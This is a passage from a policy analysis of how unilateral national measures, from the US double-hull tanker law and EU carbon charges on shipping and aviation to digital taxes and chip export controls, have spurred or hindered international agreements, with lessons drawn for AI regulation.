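The protocol also gave countries reasons to join that had nothing to do with the American example. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. These rules reduced leakage, since a factory that moved to a non-member would lose most of its customers. They also meant that countries outside the protocol would lose more trade as more countries joined.

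Poorer countries needed more than a threat to persuade them to join. The protocol let them delay their cuts for ten years, but China and India, whose use of CFCs was likely to grow quickly, refused to sign. McDonald's October 1989 report suggests they were waiting to see what help they would get. In London in June 1990, richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for replacing CFCs, and promised easier access to the technology needed. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

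## How have national rules on ships shaped pollution treaties?

A country with busy ports can make rules for foreign ships, because tankers need to enter those ports to deliver their oil. The United States and the EU have used this power several times to obtain stricter pollution treaties than other governments wanted. Their clearest success was the worldwide change to double-hulled oil tankers, which began with a 1990 American law. More recently, the United States has used the same power against a treaty, by threatening the ships of countries that support a charge on carbon emissions.

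### Why ports matter more than flags

Every ship flies the flag of the country where its owner has registered it, and that country is mainly responsible for regulating the ship. Owners can choose almost any flag, and many choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. If one of these countries tightens its rules, owners can easily avoid them by re-registering their ships elsewhere.

But a ship that changes flag still has to serve customers in the same places. A port state, a country whose ports the ship visits, can refuse entry to ships that don't meet its conditions. A coastal state has less power over ships that are only passing through its waters. Breide explains that under the law of the sea, coastal states may not hamper innocent passage or discriminate against particular countries' ships.

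The United States ran into this limit in 1977, when Congress extended American jurisdiction over ship pollution to 200 miles from the coast. Most of its NATO allies protested (Kindt 1984, *Vessel-Source Pollution and the Law of the Sea*), and the EPA afterwards enforced the law only against ships in port.

### Treaties that approved what one country had done

In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall in international waters. It was unclear whether Britain could lawfully destroy a foreign ship there. After ten days of failed salvage, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain took the legal question to the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In November 1969 governments signed a convention that lets a country act on the high seas when an accident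 gravely threatens its coast.

Schwerhoff treats this as a leader establishing a new norm. But the wreck explains the treaty at least as well as Britain's example does, since any government with a coastline could see that it might need the same power. The bombing probably determined the treaty's terms, because few governments would have told Britain that it should have let the oil drift ashore.

Canada made a bolder claim in 1970, a year after an American tanker, the Manhattan, sailed through the Northwest Passage to test a route for Alaskan oil. Its Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act asserted power over all shipping up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coasts. The government could set standards for hulls, require icebreaker escorts and order ships out. *The Law of the Sea in the “Canadian” Arctic* describes how Canada at the same time changed the terms on which it accepted international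 adjudication, so that nobody could challenge the law in court.

The United States objected. Henkin (1971), in *Arctic Anti-Pollution*, explained one worry, which was that if countries could regulate how passing tankers were built, a single country beside an important sea route could set tanker specifications for the whole world. Henkin also noted that Canada had cast the only vote against a 1969 convention on oil spill liability, and that dissatisfaction with the existing treaties probably contributed to its decision to act alone.

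Canada then sought approval for its claim in the UN negotiations on the law of the sea. Article 234 of the 1982 convention allows coastal states to make and enforce their own pollution rules in waters covered by ice for most of the year, up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Canada had worked out the main terms with the United States and the Soviet Union in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union had a long Arctic coast of its own, and the United States could accept an exception for icy waters more easily than a general right to regulate passing ships.

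Article 234 would probably not exist without the Canadian law. But it only permits coastal states to regulate, as the 1969 convention permitted them to intervene. Neither treaty required other countries to restrain themselves as the first mover had, and a treaty that does so is much harder to achieve.

### American threats and the MARPOL treaty

Most of the oil that ships put into the sea, about 80 percent according to Kindt, came from routine discharges, including tank cleaning. After unloading, a tanker filled some of its cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable, and later pumped the oily water overboard. Britain led the early attempts to limit these discharges. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the lead passed to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more power over other countries.

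In 1972 Congress told the Coast Guard to write design rules for tankers, including foreign ones that used American ports, but left time for an international conference to act first. That conference met in 1973 and produced MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The treaty required new tankers of at least 70,000 tons to have separate tanks for ballast water. The conference rejected an American proposal to require double bottoms, which put a second layer of steel beneath the cargo. Even without that requirement, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified the treaty by 1976.

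In December 1976 the Liberian tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket, one of several accidents near American coasts that winter. The following March, President Jimmy Carter ordered new rules for every tanker over 20,000 tons that called at American ports, whatever its flag. All would need separate ballast tanks, and new ones would also need double bottoms. *Doing something about oil spills* describes a domestic dispute between environmentalists and people who worried about the effects of the United States regulating alone.

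The IMO held another conference eleven months after Carter's message. It lowered the threshold for separate ballast tanks on new crude oil tankers from 70,000 to 20,000 tons, but let owners of many existing tankers wash their tanks with crude oil instead. Governments again refused to require double bottoms, and the United States accepted the compromise. The combined treaty took effect in 1983.

The American threat probably explains why this second conference happened so soon. Governments had agreed on tanker design only five years earlier and had hardly begun to ratify that agreement, and the accidents had alarmed mainly Americans. Even with the threat, the United States got only part of what it wanted.

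The ballast rule also turned out to be easy to enforce. MARPOL both limited how much oil a captain could discharge at sea and required equipment that made discharges less necessary. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found much higher compliance with the equipment rule, even though both rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave companies a strong financial reason to cheat. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, but a captain who pumps out oil at night in mid-ocean will probably get away with it.

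### From the Exxon Valdez to the double hull

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which passed its final votes without opposition. This time the United States set its own rules without waiting for an international conference. The Act required new tankers using American waters to have double hulls, which have two layers of steel on the sides as well as the bottom. It also set dates for excluding older ships.

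The law was expensive for shipowners but added little to the price of petrol. In a 1998 assessment, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated that a double-hulled tanker cost 9 to 17 percent more to build and 5 to 13 percent more to run than a single-hulled one. For a ship that would otherwise cost $80 million, that would add about $7 million to $14 million to the building cost. Replacing the world's 3,000 single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones would cost about $30 billion more over 20 years than replacing them with new single-hulled ones, or roughly 10 cents per barrel of oil.

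In November 1990 the United States proposed a double-hull requirement at the IMO, which adopted one in March 1992. The MARPOL amendments applied to tankers ordered after 6 July 1993, and required owners to convert or retire existing tankers once they reached a certain age, at most 30 years. The United States had failed to win even a double-bottom requirement in 1973 and 1978, when it had only threatened to act alone. It made the 1990 proposal after imposing its own rule, and other governments agreed to double hulls within 19 months of that rule.

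The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 changed the decision facing governments at the IMO by reducing how much a worldwide double-hull rule would add to shipowners' costs. A tanker lasts for decades, and its owner can't know which ports it will visit. A single-hulled tanker ordered after 1990 would be shut out of the American market for its whole life, so many owners had a reason to buy double hulls whatever the IMO did.

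Older tankers gave other countries a different reason to act. The National Academies noted that the American law would not necessarily force these ships to retire, since they could still trade elsewhere. Suppose 100 old tankers are split equally among four regions. If one region bans them and they all keep working, the other three regions each go from 25 tankers to about 33. The extra tankers make those regions less safe, so they gain more from adopting a ban themselves. The regions' bans are therefore strategic complements, whereas countries' efforts in Hoel's model are substitutes.

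European governments reacted this way after the Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The European Commission warned that tankers barred from American ports would come to Europe, and proposed a timetable similar to the American one. MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported that the IMO brought its own decision forward to April 2001. After the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002, the EU acted before the IMO. From October 2003, EU ports refused single-hulled tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, the cargo of both wrecks. The IMO adopted similar rules about six weeks later.

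| Rule | Adopted | Last date for most single-hulled tankers |
|---|---|---|
| US Oil Pollution Act | 1990 | 2010 in US waters, with exceptions until 2015 |
| First MARPOL timetable | 1992 | 2023 |
| MARPOL after the Erika | 2001 | 2015 |
| EU law after the Prestige | 2003 | 2010 in EU ports |
| MARPOL after the Prestige | 2003 | 2010, with exceptions until 2015 |

The wrecks explain much of the timing. EU members proposed the last change at the IMO while writing their own law, so the two decisions were partly one campaign. This is still the strongest case so far for acting first, because a worldwide double-hull rule would almost certainly have come later without the American law, and the phase-out would have been slower without European pressure.

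The United States never fully joined the agreement it had prompted. The 1992 rules also allowed a mid-deck design, which divides the cargo tanks horizontally and relies on water pressure to keep oil in a damaged ship. An industry speaker quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *TANKER INDUSTRY PROGRESSING IN CLEARING UP OPERATIONS* complained that the United States was the only IMO member to reject such alternatives. In February 2002 the United States told the IMO that the 2001 timetable would not apply to it without its specific approval, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Approval Needed Before Double Hull Requirements Will Apply to Oil Tankers* (2002). The disagreement made little practical difference to owners, who had no reason to build a mid-deck tanker that could not enter American ports.

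The quick move to double hulls led to design problems. The National Academies found that many early double-hulled tankers had cargo tanks spanning the ship's full width, with no dividing wall. In an accident, these ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled ships with one. Of the 19 designs in the study, four could become unstable while loading or unloading. The committee worried that the United States had taken the lead in requiring double hulls but not in working out how to build them properly. The IMO began to fix the stability problem first.

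### One law, two results

The same 1990 law moved the United States further from an agreement on who pays for oil spills. A 1969 international convention made shipowners liable for damage, and a 1971 convention created a fund to supplement their payments. Kindt reports that the first capped an owner's liability at about $18.5 million and the second raised the limit to between $62 million and $79 million. By 1983 the Senate had ratified neither, ostensibly because the limits were too low.

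In 1984 governments agreed on much higher limits on shipowners' liability for oil spills, partly to attract the United States, and made the new terms almost impossible to bring into force without it. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up alone. Congress set its own limits in the Oil Pollution Act, removed them for owners who were grossly negligent or had broken safety rules, and let individual states impose unlimited liability. The 1984 terms never took effect. In 1992 other governments revised them so that the terms could take effect without the United States, which has still not joined.

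Hull and liability rules developed differently partly because a tanker has the same hull in every port but can carry extra insurance for American voyages. Owners therefore benefit from a single worldwide hull standard, while different liability rules can exist side by side. Control of its ports gave the United States a way to spread its hull rule, but it also let the country manage without a liability treaty, because it could demand proof of insurance from every ship that arrived.

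The EU made a similar threat over liability, with a different result. Its members already belonged to the conventions and wanted more compensation under them. In 2000, after the Erika oil spill, the Commission proposed a separate European fund of €1 billion. In 2003, governments created an optional extra layer of international compensation that raised the total available to roughly $1 billion per spill, and the EU dropped its own plan.

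### Europe puts a price on ships' carbon

The EU has tried to repeat this success with greenhouse gases. In 2015 it ordered large ships using its ports to report their carbon emissions, and the IMO adopted a worldwide reporting system the following year. In January 2024 the EU brought shipping into its emissions trading system, which requires companies to hand over an allowance for each tonne they emit. Unlike the EU's earlier charge on foreign airlines, the shipping rules have applied to long international journeys from the start.

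The charge covers all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages into or out of the EU. If a ship emits 2,000 tonnes on its way from China to Spain and allowances cost €70 a tonne, its owner owes €70,000. The EU phased the charge in, from 40 percent of the covered emissions for 2024 to all of them for 2026.

A ship could avoid most of the cost by stopping in Morocco just before Spain, because only half of the short final voyage would count. To prevent this, the EU ignores container ships' stops at certain nearby ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco. Leakage can therefore occur even when a rule depends on access to ports, but the regulator can tell from a map which ports ships are likely to use.

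The law also requires the Commission to review the European price on emissions if the IMO adopts a worldwide one. If the IMO has not done so by 2028, the Commission must consider charging for more than half of the emissions from voyages to and from other countries. Other governments can stop Europe from collecting this money only by agreeing to a global scheme.

### The net-zero framework

In April 2025 IMO members approved such a scheme in draft, by 63 votes to 16. The net-zero framework would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce about 85 percent of the industry's emissions. It would set two limits on greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy from a ship's fuel, and both would become stricter every year. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund that rewards the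 cleanest ships and helps poorer countries.

American diplomats walked out of the April talks. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, argue that the US government objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. They put the cost at only about $15 per American a year by 2030. The United States, the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, also wants any scheme to count the gas as a clean enough fuel.

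In August 2025, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans. In October, a week before the vote on final adoption, the US administration said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework (Mcarthur, 2025). It also said it might block their ships from American ports. On 17 October, members voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

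The framework still lacked enough support for adoption in 2026. At the spring meeting, 55 countries supported it and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to IFSMA's *Progress with Net Zero Framework*. Adoption takes two-thirds of the votes, which would be 71 of those 106 countries. In November, Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, said that any alternative should have a single target, voluntary compliance, and no carbon tax or IMO fund (Ship & Bunker, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*, 2026).

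DiBella also warned the main flag states that supporting the framework could cost them "billions of dollars" through sanctions on ships and cargo, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Flag states are a sensible target because countries with half the world's tonnage can block an amendment even after the IMO adopts it. Flag states also depend on their customers' ships being able to enter American ports.

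On 4 December 2026 the IMO put off adoption again without a vote. Members agreed on a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new text would begin with one limit instead of two, though how strict it would be is not yet settled. Companies that exceeded the limit could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, so they might profit from missing their targets. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from January 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) says the adjourned adoption session could reconvene that October.

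The European charge probably helped the framework get as far as it did. As DeSombre's theory would predict, the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a worldwide scheme to replace charges like the EU's so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions. But the IMO had promised in 2023 to adopt a pricing measure by 2025, and Pacific island states were campaigning for a stricter one than the EU wanted, so some version would probably have reached a vote even without the European charge.

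There is also little sign that Europe's action led other countries to do less. Carbon Brief lists China and Brazil among the framework's supporters. But the United States, which has the same kind of power over ports as the EU, opposes it. In the tanker cases, the main objectors were shipowners and flag states, which could not deny ships access to a comparable market.

### How far AI resembles shipping

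A large market gives a government some of the same power over AI companies that ports give it over ships. But a ship is useless if it can't enter a port, while a frontier model can be valuable to its developer, or to the developer's own government, without being sold abroad. A foreign regulator would have little control over that use by denying access to its market.

The home countries of AI companies are also better able to retaliate than Liberia was when the United States changed the rules for Liberian tankers. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which have large markets of their own, so an outsider that tried to regulate them would face the threat of retaliation that the EU now faces over carbon.

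Inspection is also harder for AI, because a data centre does not visit foreign ports as a tanker does, and examining a finished model does not reveal everything its developer did while training it. Mitchell's comparison suggests writing rules about things that inspectors can check directly. A requirement for security equipment in a data centre would be more like the ballast rule, while a limit on what researchers may do inside a laboratory would be more like the limit on discharges at sea. Even the equipment rule would work only if foreign inspectors were allowed into the data centre.

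The American ban pushed Europe to follow in a way that may have no close parallel in AI. A tanker barred from Texas has to go somewhere else, which makes the problem worse there. A model banned in one country does not become more common in others as a result, because software can be used in many places at once. Those other countries have the same reason to ban it as before, unless its developer responds by trying harder to sell it to them.

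The stage of development that a national AI rule covers may determine whether it spreads like the hull standard or stays local like the liability rules. Developers can cheaply add a warning label or a content filter for one country's users, but training a separate frontier model for each market would be very expensive. If a large market required safety work during training, developers would therefore have a reason to do that work once and sell the same model everywhere.

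## When does pressure on foreign companies bring agreement, and when retaliation?

Other countries rarely object when a government restrains only its own companies, though they may free ride on that restraint. If the government makes foreign companies comply too, free riding becomes harder, but those companies' home governments have a reason to retaliate. The EU's charge on airline emissions and national taxes on technology companies both drew threats of retaliation, and both led to international agreements that required less of those companies than the original rules did.

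The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky has defended some pressure of this kind. He argues that governments often can't agree on anything effective, so the real alternative to acting alone is doing nothing, and that acting alone can start the process that produces a treaty. He would therefore judge each measure by whether it advances the ends we want. He understands why people usually prefer negotiated rules, and there are good reasons to: foreigners have no vote in the country that imposes a rule on them, only large markets can impose one, and a worthy aim may disguise protection for domestic industry.

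Shaffer and Bodansky (2011), in *Transnationalism, Unilateralism and International Law*, add that international law should guard against self-serving unilateral measures without blocking useful ones. This is hard to apply because the governments best placed to object are those whose own companies bear the burden. Jones, in *Trade Measures as a Tool to Influence Environmental Policy Abroad*, proposes a stricter test, under which the United States would use trade barriers only against behaviour that blatantly and dangerously violates a widely accepted international norm. That test would rule out trade barriers by most countries that regulate first, since they act before others have accepted the norm.

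### When trade sanctions make a later agreement cheaper

Urpelainen (2013), in *Promoting International Environmental Cooperation Through Unilateral Action*, models a country that makes foreign exporters follow its environmental rules. He finds that this can greatly help later cooperation, but only if the exporters adopt clean technology and thereby make it cheaper for the rest of their country's economy.

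Suppose cleaning up a factory costs country B 10, and an agreement would bring B benefits worth 8 for each factory it cleans up, so B refuses to sign. Country A then bans imports from dirty factories, and B's exporters clean up to keep their customers. If cleaning up B's other factories still costs 10 each, B still refuses. But if the exporters' experience lowers that cost to 7, B gains by signing. If the exporters sell their dirty goods elsewhere instead, the cost stays at 10 and B still refuses.

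An AI developer that builds a better testing method in order to sell in Europe might also use it on the products it sells at home, and other developers in its country might copy the method.

Sanctions can also hinder agreement. Cirone and Urpelainen (2013) show that sanctions make a unilateral policy cheaper for the country that adopts it, because free riders no longer gain an unfair advantage over its companies. But the country's threat to drop the policy if others refuse to join then becomes less believable, as with American cuts in CFCs.

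### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. In 2002 the EU said it would act on its own if ICAO reached no agreement that year. *Competing Climate Change Responses* (Dobson 2020) calls this the EU's "ultimatum strategy". ICAO reached no agreement, and in 2008 the EU adopted a law that would bring flights into its emissions trading system from 2012. Airlines would need emission allowances for the whole of any flight to or from an EU airport, including the part over the ocean or another country.

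The immediate cost to airlines was small because the EU gave them most of their allowances free. If a flight from Beijing carried 300 passengers and emitted 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the airline had to buy a quarter of its allowances at €7 a tonne, it would pay €350, or a little over €1 per passenger. Foreign governments objected mainly to the principle that the EU could charge for emissions outside its own airspace.

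The law stated that the EU could waive the charge if other countries or an international body regulated emissions adequately. *EU climate change unilateralism* (Scott and Rajamani, 2011) therefore describes the law's reach abroad as contingent.

Few governments took the offer. US airlines sued over the EU's emissions trading scheme and lost in the EU's highest court in December 2011. In February 2012, China forbade its airlines to take part without permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. More than twenty governments met in Moscow that month to discuss countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to prohibit US airlines from complying.

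*On the flightpath to success* (Petsonk, 2013) reports that ICAO formed a high-level group in November 2012 to work on an international approach, and that the EU responded by offering to "stop the clock" for a year. The suspension covered flights that airlines had already made in 2012, so they never had to pay for long-haul routes. Dobson attributes the retreat to threats of economic sanctions. The EU later extended the suspension to keep the talks going, and in 2016 ICAO adopted a global scheme, CORSIA.

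| | EU charge as planned for 2012 | ICAO scheme of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | All those to, from or within the EU | International flights between participating countries |
| What airlines must cover | Every tonne | Growth above a baseline |
| Overall limit on emissions | Yes | No |
| Participation | Compulsory from the start | Voluntary from 2021, compulsory for larger aviation countries from 2027 |

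If international aviation's emissions grew from 100 units to 130, airlines under the ICAO scheme would pay for projects elsewhere that claim to save 30 units, and could keep growing. Under the EU's rules, they would need allowances for all 130 units, from a fixed supply. The EU's rules still would not have capped flying, because airlines can buy allowances from other industries. Sandbag's *Putting a seat belt on allowance use* (2026) notes that aviation has emitted more than its own allocation in every year except 2020 and 2021.

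The agreement was therefore much weaker than the rule it replaced, but it covers a wider range of flights, including those between Tokyo and Los Angeles, which the EU never tried to charge. It would probably have come later without the European threat, since ICAO had achieved little in the fifteen years after Kyoto. Dobson says only that the EU's strategy "partially catalysed" it. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 also added pressure, and airlines wanted one worldwide scheme instead of several regional ones.

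The weaker ICAO agreement has since become an argument against the EU's stronger rule. In 2019 ICAO declared its scheme the only global market-based measure for international flights, and Dobson notes that no EU member formally reserved its position. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed charging for flights between Europe and places within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt from 2029. According to Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, the Commission chose this plan after opposition to a charge on all departing flights, and it would cover Istanbul and Dubai but not the United States or China. Those two countries had resisted most effectively in 2012.

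ICAO complained that the EU's aviation emissions plan would undermine its own scheme, CORSIA. At an ICAO conference in Montreal in November, Saudi Arabia said CORSIA should remain the sole measure, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt (Corry, *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*, 2026). IATA, the airlines' trade association, has also asked governments to strengthen CORSIA (*Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework*, 2026).

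### Taxes on technology companies

Countries normally tax a foreign company's profits only if it has a physical presence there, so a technology company can earn a great deal in France while reporting most of the profit elsewhere. Governments tried to agree on a remedy through the OECD in 2015 and failed. In 2019 France introduced a 3 percent tax on large companies' revenue from digital services, and most of the companies large enough to be covered were American.

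The United States called France's digital services tax discriminatory and announced tariffs of 25 percent on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics. In 2021 it announced similar tariffs against Britain, India and four other countries. It suspended all of these tariffs to leave time for talks. That October, 136 countries agreed on a two-part tax deal.

One part would have replaced the digital taxes. Countries where a very large, very profitable company had customers would share the right to tax a quarter of any profit it made beyond 10 percent of its sales. The other part set a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits in each country.

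A hypothetical company with €30 billion in profit on €100 billion of worldwide sales, €5 billion of them in France, would owe €150 million under the French digital tax. The deal to replace that tax would have divided €5 billion of the profit (a quarter of the amount above €10 billion) among countries. Taxed at 25 percent, France's €250 million share would have brought in about €63 million. The deal would have raised less from this company, but it would also have reached highly profitable companies outside the technology industry.

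The replacement for national digital taxes never took effect. It needed a treaty that could not enter into force without the United States, and governments never opened that treaty for signature. France, Britain, Italy and Spain kept their digital taxes.

The minimum tax became law in dozens of countries and went well beyond the digital taxes, but those taxes did less to bring it about. The United States had imposed a minimum tax on its own companies' foreign profits in 2017, and the Biden administration wanted other countries to have one so that it could tax American companies more heavily without putting them at a disadvantage. DeSombre found the same desire for a level playing field among shrimpers.

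Donald Trump rejected the minimum tax deal on returning to office in January 2025. That May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes the bill treated as unfair. In June the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. More than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still owe any minimum tax a country charges on profits they earn there, but other governments can't collect the difference when those companies pay less than the minimum elsewhere.

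Canada gave way even faster. Trump broke off trade talks over its digital tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada announced two days later that it would repeal the tax.

National digital taxes probably brought the 2021 deal sooner, because they gave Washington and its technology companies a reason to negotiate for their removal. However, the part of the deal that these taxes did most to produce failed. The minimum tax survived in a form that binds American companies less than others, which is a poor result for governments that set out to tax American companies more.

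### American pressure on Europe's digital rules

The EU's AI Act also binds foreign companies, so it risks the same response. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he thought discriminated against American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Europe should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel. A month later the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital rules.

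Washington aimed most of this pressure at European laws on online content and competition. Europe did not repeal them, and in December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. American pressure may have contributed, but the Commission might well have proposed the delay without it, because many European companies had asked for one and the technical standards needed for compliance were late.

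The EU put pressure on airlines because it wanted other governments to regulate aviation emissions, and it would have accepted their rules in place of its own. The Trump administration, by contrast, is pressing the EU mostly to get rid of its rules. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation. If the EU gave in, there would be less regulation, and no international agreement would replace the rules it dropped.

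### Are chip controls a bargaining tool?

American export controls reach far beyond American companies because almost every advanced chip depends on American software, equipment or designs. The United States can therefore require licences for chips made in Taiwan and sold to a third country. The Cairo Review says the controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, into the contest with China.

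Chinese developers legally avoided the controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent any computing power abroad.

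Supporters of chip controls hope the controls will eventually leave rivals better off accepting an agreement than refusing one. Suppose that, without controls, China's position is worth 10 to it with no agreement and 8 under an agreement limiting frontier AI, so it refuses. If chip controls reduce the value of its position by 4, refusing leaves it with 6, and it accepts an agreement that would end the controls. But if it expects the controls to continue even if it signs, signing leaves it with only 4, so it still refuses. It also refuses if its own chips become good enough that the controls reduce the value by only 1, because refusing then leaves it with 9.

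US export controls on chips have had some bargaining value. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after stopping them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to supplies of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need. But Washington obtained minerals in return, not restraint on AI. Its export rules specify which chips need a licence but not which safety measures would remove that requirement, so Beijing has to guess. The EU, by contrast, set out the terms of its aviation waiver in the law, where foreign governments could read them.

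China also had a choke point in rare earths. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on them, days after Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By the end of the month, each side had agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

In November 2024, two years after the American controls began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington also outlined a dialogue on AI in the same month that it tightened the rules on remote access. The Cairo Review therefore goes too far when it argues that American policy has blocked progress on an international system for AI safety and will continue to do so. But neither the agreement nor the dialogue limits anyone's frontier models. China has spent four years under controls meant to slow its AI industry, and its government may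 reasonably suspect that a proposed safety limit has the same purpose.

The controls also encourage China to stop needing American chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up this effort more than they caused it. Moonshot's reported estimate suggests China still has some way to go. The United States therefore has leverage now, but may have less by the time it decides what to ask China for.

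### Which countries give way

*Unilateral Corporate Regulation* argues that large economies can and do impose their rules on international companies. American wildlife policy shows that this can work well against governments that need the American market and can't retaliate. According to Jones, Chile, Peru and South Korea joined the whaling convention or took steps to join in 1978, when they faced American trade barriers. In 1991 Japan agreed to stop importing hawksbill turtle shells after a threat to exports worth more than $300 million.

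How much foreign exporters depend on the market also matters. The American shrimp law helped bring about a binding treaty on turtles in the Americas, where exporters needed American buyers, but governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia had signed only a memorandum of understanding by 2011, as Shaffer and Bodansky note.

A large market does not give a government enough leverage when the target country has one too. The EU was one of the world's biggest aviation markets in 2012, but China could withhold aircraft orders and the United States could forbid its airlines to comply with the EU's emissions rules. This also explains why Washington could force Canada to drop its digital services tax in two days but had to make a truce with Beijing over export controls.

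Targets also seem more willing to comply with a rule they consider fair. The whaling threats backed a moratorium that most of the countries concerned had accepted, whereas the EU wrote its aviation rules alone and France's tax fell mostly on another country's companies. Fairness is hard to separate from power here, because Chile and Peru would have had trouble resisting an unfair demand too. Compliance under pressure also may not last. Norway announced in 1986 that it would suspend commercial whaling, but resumed it in 1993.

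The country applying the pressure has to keep its side of the bargain. After the American tuna ban, the United States and several Latin American countries made their voluntary limits on dolphin deaths binding in 1998. Shaffer and Bodansky report that the United States had promised to revise its "dolphin safe" label in return, but kept denying the label to some tuna caught in compliance with the agreement. Mexico took the dispute to the World Trade Organization.

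An international body that can take over the issue also helps. When ICAO formed its high-level group, the EU could suspend its charge and say that the threat had worked, and the OECD gave the United States a similar reason to suspend its tariffs. Both bodies already included the relevant governments and had years of technical work to draw on. The UN's dialogue on AI governance can't adopt binding standards. A government that wanted to trade its AI rules or chip controls for an international agreement would first have to find or create a forum for negotiating one.

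## What have national AI laws done for international agreement so far?

National AI laws have so far done more to shape the terms of international agreements than to bring them about. The only binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Work on the treaty began in 2019, before any major country had a general AI law, and the treaty has not yet entered into force. The other international texts are non-binding, and some came before the laws they resemble.

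### Which rules are in force

The EU is applying its AI Act in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The biggest stage was due on 2 August 2026, when companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have had to start testing and documenting them. On 24 July the EU published a law postponing these duties. They will now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

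The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons for the change. The minister who announced the change called it a step towards a more competitive Europe. Critics told Reuters, in *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), that Europe was caving in to large technology companies.

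The retreat is only partial. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU's AI Office also kept its August 2026 date for taking on its full enforcement role. The amendment also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

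| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Partly in force, with high-risk duties delayed |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labels | In force, the labelling rules since September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025, with no penalties |
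| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, requires independent audits |
| United States (federal) | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary government access to frontier models before release |

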